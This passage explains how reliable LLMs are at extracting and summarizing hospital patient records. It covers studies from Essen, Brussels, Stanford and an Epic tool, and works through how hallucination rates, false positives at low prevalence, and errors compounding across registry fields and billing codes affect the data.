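Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues in Essen used extraction to add information to cancer patients' records (*Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, 2026). They ran Meta's Llama 4 Scout on notes and discharge reports from 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. Most of the comorbidities it extracted were absent from the hospital's coded diagnoses. The researchers reviewed a sample of the comorbidities missing from the codes and confirmed 266 of 269 in the lung cancer group and 242 of 251 in the colon cancer group.

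A study that used those codes as its reference standard would have counted nearly all of these correct findings as errors. But the review covered only conditions the LLM reported, so it doesn't measure how many the LLM missed.

The extracted data also improved predictions of survival. For lung cancer, adding them to stage, age and sex raised the C-index from 0.64 to 0.72. The C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival.

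In one extracted field, the LLM marked 73% of patients with stage I lung cancer as "high-risk", and across all stages, patients with that label unexpectedly survived longer than others after adjustment for stage and other factors. A prediction model can still use such a field if it is consistently related to survival, but people using a registry would probably take "high-risk" at face value.

### Assistants built into the record system

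The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant that answers questions about a patient from within the record system. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it in five months. The most common use, at 36.8%, was looking up specific information, which is close to extraction.

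During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of the assistant's 815 responses (5.8%). In hospital-wide use, the share rated fell below 1%, with 190 ratings in five months. Busy doctors may have stopped reporting errors, so the drop doesn't show that there were fewer of them. Griot and colleagues studied adoption and didn't audit the answers, so the assistant's error rate is unknown. They suggest checking a systematic sample of conversations instead of relying on ratings.

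The comments from the pilot also show that ratings are hard to interpret, because a count of negative ratings would include a true statement and miss an error. The only hallucination that users reported was a statement that palliative care was under consideration, which the record didn't mention but the doctor confirmed was true. Another doctor gave a positive rating to a response that described an eye operation incorrectly. The response attributed procedures to one muscle that the surgeon's letter had assigned to two.

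Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. Some omissions occurred because the information never reached the LLM. The assistant received at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, up to 50,000 characters. A fault in the indexing also kept some pathology results out, and a better model would not have found them.

Stanford's hospitals have published more about errors in a similar assistant, ChatEHR. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) sampled 10% of conversations from its first 12 weeks of general use. An automated method split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the patient's record. The 719 summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it) each. Most of the errors found by manual review during the pilot involved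 the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the purpose of a patient's tests.

Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of ratings were positive. Users may have found a summary helpful despite an error or two, or they may not have noticed the errors.

Unsupported claims seem to have clustered in certain summaries. Half of the summaries had at most one. If the claims had been spread at random, with the same average of 2.33 per summary, only about a third would have had so few.

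### The denominator of the 12% hallucination rate

A medRxiv preprint from August 2026, by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, evaluated a summarizing tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results. The researchers divided 671 summaries into 40,452 short statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The headline figure is therefore a share of statements, though it could be read as a share of summaries.

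Each summary had about 60 statements, so the detector flagged an average of seven per summary. That is three times the Stanford figure of 2.33 unsupported claims, but the two teams used different detectors and may have split the text differently.

The 12% hallucination rate is uncertain because the detector makes errors. The researchers validated it on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements and disagreed on nine. That 3% disagreement rate is a quarter of the hallucination rate. The true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if they were all missed hallucinations.

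The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Much of the text in hospital records is duplicated, so it may have covered a larger share of the information, but it could still have left out important facts. In only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries generated for the same case did both summaries have the same meaning, so two doctors who asked for a summary of the same patient could receive different facts.

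### Privacy rules and the choice of model

Some hospitals can't send patient data to an outside provider, so they can use only models that run on their own equipment. Saint-Luc bought a $400,000 server that can run a model with 235 billion parameters. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne, used three older graphics processors with 72 GB of memory in total. On that hardware, each parameter took up four bytes, so a model with 24 billion parameters needed about 96 GB, and part of it had to run from the server's ordinary memory. The study tested no larger models, so its poor results on side effects of immunotherapy are evidence only about small models.

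A hospital could also remove names and other identifying details before sending notes elsewhere. The small LLMs in Lausanne were poor at finding these details, with a macro-averaged F1 of at most 0.34, while an encoder trained for the task scored 0.94.

### False positives when a condition is rare

As in the earlier pulmonary embolism example, most of an extractor's flags can be wrong when a condition is rare. The false positives also inflate estimates of how common the condition is. Suppose 2% of 10,000 notes describe patients with a particular condition, and an extractor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%:

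- True positives = 95% of 200 = 190
- False positives = 2% of 9,800 = 196

The extractor flags 386 patients, so the condition appears to have a prevalence of 3.9%, almost twice the true 2%. The table shows how the results change with true prevalence.

| True prevalence | True positives | False positives | Share of flags that are correct | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 200 | 9% | 2.2% |
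| 2% | 190 | 196 | 49% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 120 | 97% | 39.2% |

A test on a sample with many positive cases can make an extractor's flags look much more reliable than they will be in ordinary records.

A low share of correct flags is acceptable in some systems. At Stanford, one ChatEHR program looks for infections after surgery, and trained reviewers check the patients it flags. Shah and colleagues designed it to miss few infections, accepting many false alarms, and set a target of 10% for the share of flags that reviewers confirm. Nine false alarms for every real infection may be worthwhile when the alternative is to read every chart, but the data would be almost useless if the program wrote its flags straight into a registry.

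### Errors across a whole record

As with the Charlson scores, small error rates add up across a record. If a form has 17 fields, the extractor is 98% accurate on each and the errors are independent, 71% of records (0.98^17) will be entirely correct. For 95% of records to be entirely correct, the extractor would need to be 99.7% accurate on each field. On a form with 238 questions, like the one for the stroke registry that Lanz and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of forms would be entirely correct if the extractor were 98% accurate on each question.

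The share of records with no errors is higher if errors cluster in a few difficult notes. In 10,000 records with 17 fields each, an accuracy of 98% means 3,400 wrong values. If all of these were in the same 200 records, 98% of records would be correct. If each were in a different record, only 66% would be. Errors clustered in Stanford's summaries, which suggests that the real figure may often be higher than the 71% expected if errors were independent, though those were written summaries and not forms.

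The effect of errors also depends on how many fields someone uses. A researcher who selects patients by three of the 17 fields would have all three right for about 94% of patients.

### Registries and prevalence estimates

False positives can make real differences between groups of patients look smaller. Suppose that 20% of patients with the condition that affects 2% of patients die within a year, compared with 10% of other patients. Of the 386 patients the extractor flags, 190 have the condition and 196 don't, so about 15% of those flagged die. Among the patients it doesn't flag, about 10% die. A registry would show patients with the condition as 1.5 times as likely to die, when they are actually twice as likely.

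Errors can also make groups look different when they aren't. If doctors at one hospital mention a disease more often to rule it out, the extractor may have a specificity of 98% there and 99% at another hospital. If the true prevalence were 2% at both, the measured prevalence would be 3.9% at the first and 2.9% at the second.

Researchers can correct a prevalence estimate if they know the extractor's error rates:

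- True prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.0386 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02, which is the true prevalence. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. Assuming 97% would give an estimated prevalence of 0.9%, and assuming 99% would give 3.0%. Even a check of 500 patients without the condition might not rule out either value, because ten errors in 500 are compatible with a specificity from about 96.3% to 99.0%.

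The correction also works only for totals. It doesn't show which of the 386 flagged patients are false positives, so a researcher who needs a list of patients still has to check their notes.

### Billing codes

A discharge summary can mention a condition that the hospital is not allowed to code for that admission. In the United States, the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) have a separate section on which additional diagnoses to report for hospital stays. Broadly, a condition must have affected the patient's care during the stay, for example by requiring treatment, tests or extra monitoring.

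In the invented note, doctors stopped metoprolol because of bradycardia, so there is a good case for coding it. If the note also mentioned a broken wrist from ten years earlier, an extractor could correctly record the fracture as history, but a coder would not normally report it as a current injury. Atrial fibrillation inferred from apixaban would not be coded either, because no doctor diagnosed it in the note.

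HCC Buddy points out in its article on the study of 350 discharge summaries that the model only had to decide whether a condition was present. A coder must also determine whether the doctor addressed the condition during that encounter and whether the note is specific enough for the code. For instance, a note that mentions only "diabetes" may not be enough for a code that requires the type and any complications.

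HCC Buddy also warns that a tool that closely matches past billing codes will reproduce the unjustified ones. If a hospital has repeatedly billed for an old diagnosis without support in the notes, a model that suggests the same code will appear accurate. The hospital might have to defend those charges in an audit, and researchers who later use the billing data would count patients as having a disease they don't have.

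### Treatment decisions

A few wrong values may make little difference in a large dataset, but a doctor treating one patient may act on a single wrong value. If an extractor missed the bradycardia in the invented note, a doctor who saw only the extracted data might restart metoprolol and slow the patient's heart again.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient who was invited to diabetic screening although he didn't have diabetes. An AI-generated summary in his record listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and gave a fake hospital address. According to the part of the story quoted by Patient Safety Learning, a patient safety charity, he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and likely angina. A National Health Service (NHS) representative said that the practice made limited use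 of supervised AI and called the case a one-off human error. Human supervision evidently didn't stop the false diagnosis from reaching his record.

A false entry that leads to an unnecessary screening appointment does little harm, but the same entry could affect a prescription or a decision about surgery. A single missing word can create such an entry. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that a patient in England was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, after software that writes notes from consultations left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination". An extractor that misses a negation would also put a false diagnosis in the record.

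The report, by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, found that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes. They can do that only if they see their records, and they are unlikely to see the entries a hospital extracts for a registry or research database.
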